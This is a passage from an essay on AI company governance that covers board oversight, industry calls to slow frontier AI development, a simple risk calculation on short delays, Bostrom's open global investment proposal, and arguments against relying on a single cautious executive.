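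Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who fired Altman nearly destroyed the company, but he returned and most of them lost their seats. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among OpenAI's more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies.

The comparison is useful, but Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no public crisis. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. It is hard to say that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of their aim, since Altman would also have stayed if they had done nothing, and Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors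 may have had reasons other than safety.

Ben & Jerry's also fits the usual complaint that overseers are too weak. Its directors had the motive to act and some authority, but Unilever controlled the business and bypassed them. In the terms used for OpenAI's board, they lacked staying power. A more powerful overseer would probably have achieved its aim, though it might have cost Unilever even more money.

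Fried and Reiter's solution is to give shareholders a "kill switch", their name for the failsafe in Anthropic's trust. They expect investors to use it when guardians behave unreasonably, but to hold back when humanity is really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This depends on investors recognising the danger. If guardians acted on early or confidential evidence, a sensible delay could look unreasonable to investors.

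Fried and Reiter do not claim to know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians. But they agree with the sceptics about the race, writing that if only one or two companies have guardians, "unguarded" rivals will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies abandon.

### The calls to slow down

By summer 2026, leaders of the AI companies were making part of this argument themselves. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

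On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the whole industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He had thought such proposals made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now worried about AI speeding up AI research and about the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

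The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

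Anthropic committed to only the first step of Amodei's proposal, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports. It has also told investors that most of the slowing must happen across the industry. The proposal does not require anyone to stop training models, and a company could follow the first step without slowing down.

The other leaders' replies were warm but promised little. Altman agreed with the essay and offered outside evaluators similar access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that did so would still be free to use a dangerous model internally. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction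 was right but the details needed work. He had already proposed a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each does best commercially by continuing while the others slow down. The September statements fit this description, since the leaders of four rival developers agreed on the danger and none promised to slow down alone. Executives who wanted credit for caution without slowing down would probably have said the same things. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would presumably keep its lead.

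The sacrifices companies have made are better evidence. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing in September. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but finds that at other times it does not. These examples support the claim that restraint hurts a company commercially, but they also show that companies will sometimes accept the loss, at least for a few weeks.

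Rivals occasionally copy a cautious practice, too. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators within hours, although the access OpenAI has provided so far falls well short of that promise. Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top". thezvi objects that Anthropic also encourages other companies to build superintelligence faster, and that it could set the same example from second place.

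Competitors seem more likely to copy a modest safeguard, or a practice that helps a company hire, than a long pause. No leading developer has paused for several months to see whether the others would follow, so the claim that they would keep going is untested. But nobody has given a convincing reason to expect them to stop.

### What a short delay can achieve

Suppose a leading company could finish a powerful model now, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, or spend another month on safety and cut that chance to 1%. The delay might let a rival finish first with a model that carries a 4% risk. If only the first such model matters, the total risk after a delay is 1% plus three percentage points times the chance of losing the lead. Waiting is safer as long as that chance is below one in three.

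The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is:

| Risk from the rival's model | Waiting lowers the total risk if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 4% | 33% |
| 10% | 11% |

A delay of weeks differs from a halt. For example, suppose a company has a three-month lead. It is unlikely to lose that lead by spending three weeks on tests, but it almost certainly would by stopping for a year. If each company's model adds danger regardless of who finishes first, waiting reduces the risk even when rivals overtake the company that waits.

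The table also shows how the race can become an excuse. Executives who believe their rival's model carries a 10% risk will reject almost any delay, and the rival's executives may believe the same about them. Each company could then release a model with a 2% risk when both would have been safer at 1%. A board can help by asking for evidence about the rival's progress and safeguards instead of accepting its chief executive's impression.

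Internal overseers can also notice problems that lawmakers did not foresee. Before the Hugging Face attack, the law did not require OpenAI to run monitors on every internal test, but a committee could have quickly required it. The delays that Zico Kolter described in court did not cause a staff revolt or make the company irrelevant. They show that some restraint is possible, but they may have been too short to show more than that.

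The evidence therefore supports the first three steps of the sceptics' argument better than the fourth. Restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, employees and partners can overwhelm a board, and rivals would probably continue during a long pause. But this doesn't mean an overseer must always give in or ruin the company, because many useful decisions take only weeks and use up little of the company's lead. The argument is strongest when an overseer wants a company to stop building AGI for a year or more while others continue.

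### Open global investment

If companies can't restrain themselves for long, a government might take over the work of building AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to keep AGI inside companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them.

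He argues, in part, that corporate and property law is familiar and tested, unlike an institution designed in a hurry for AGI. He also thinks private ownership would make it harder for a president or general to take sole control, because the company and the government could each resist the other. Foreign rivals could share in the profits instead of racing or sabotaging the project.

Bostrom argues that wide share ownership would also be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for a US government project and 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Both are extremely unequal, so the advantage is modest, and the comparison measures who owns shares more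 than who controls the company.

Bostrom's example shows how far ownership and control can diverge. If the founders held 1% of all shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, and everyone else held shares with one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that these numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread. But founders tend to resist this, and Anthropic's founders kept a majority in most shareholder votes when the company went public.

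Bostrom also responds to Tallarita, arguing that new regulations would take too long to write in a period of very fast progress. Much would then depend on the judgment of the people in charge, as it does with commanders in a war, which makes internal oversight more important. He suggests that the board could meet more often and have its own resources, and that officials could meet regularly with the company or work inside it. He still leaves room for regulation, since the government could block a product or stop development until a company met safety standards.

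More seriously, the plan relies on financial interests that could make the government less likely to order a halt. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure, but they would also lose money if the government halted a dangerous model. By the reasoning in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, giving them a stake in the profits creates more superstakeholders, some of whom would write the laws.

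Wide ownership also doesn't end the race. Bostrom concedes that a developer is less able to pause when others are close behind, and that if one company gives up a harmful product, another may sell it. A version of his proposal with a single company would avoid these problems, but the government would have to suppress or merge that company's competitors, creating a private monopoly instead of a public one. He doesn't choose between the two versions. He makes a reasonable case against nationalising AGI, but his proposal does little to help a board slow down when its company has several competitors.

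### Relying on one cautious executive

Amodei has called for a slowdown, but he has also discouraged people from trusting him to carry it out. In a television interview broadcast in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, including himself, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026). Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but argues that the danger is a reason to stop giving Amodei so much power.

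Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, has moved toward a similar view. She and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves, and in November 2026 she held that safety must not depend on trusting one person. This applies even to a cautious chief executive, who can change their mind, leave, or find that caution has become too expensive.

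Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) covers principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Laws would also bind rivals, which no board can do. In the meantime, companies may not be free to agree on a slower pace, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it is unclear whether enforcers would allow an agreement to slow AI development. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support. The voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September did not set a common pace.

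If the government made it lawful for AI companies to coordinate, a company's own overseers could help make coordination work. A board could promise in advance to pause a certain kind of training if named rivals also paused and outside evaluators confirmed it. Executives could then no longer answer every request for delay by pointing to competitors. OpenAI's safety committee or the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could hold executives to the promise, which would be much easier than getting them to pause while rivals continued.
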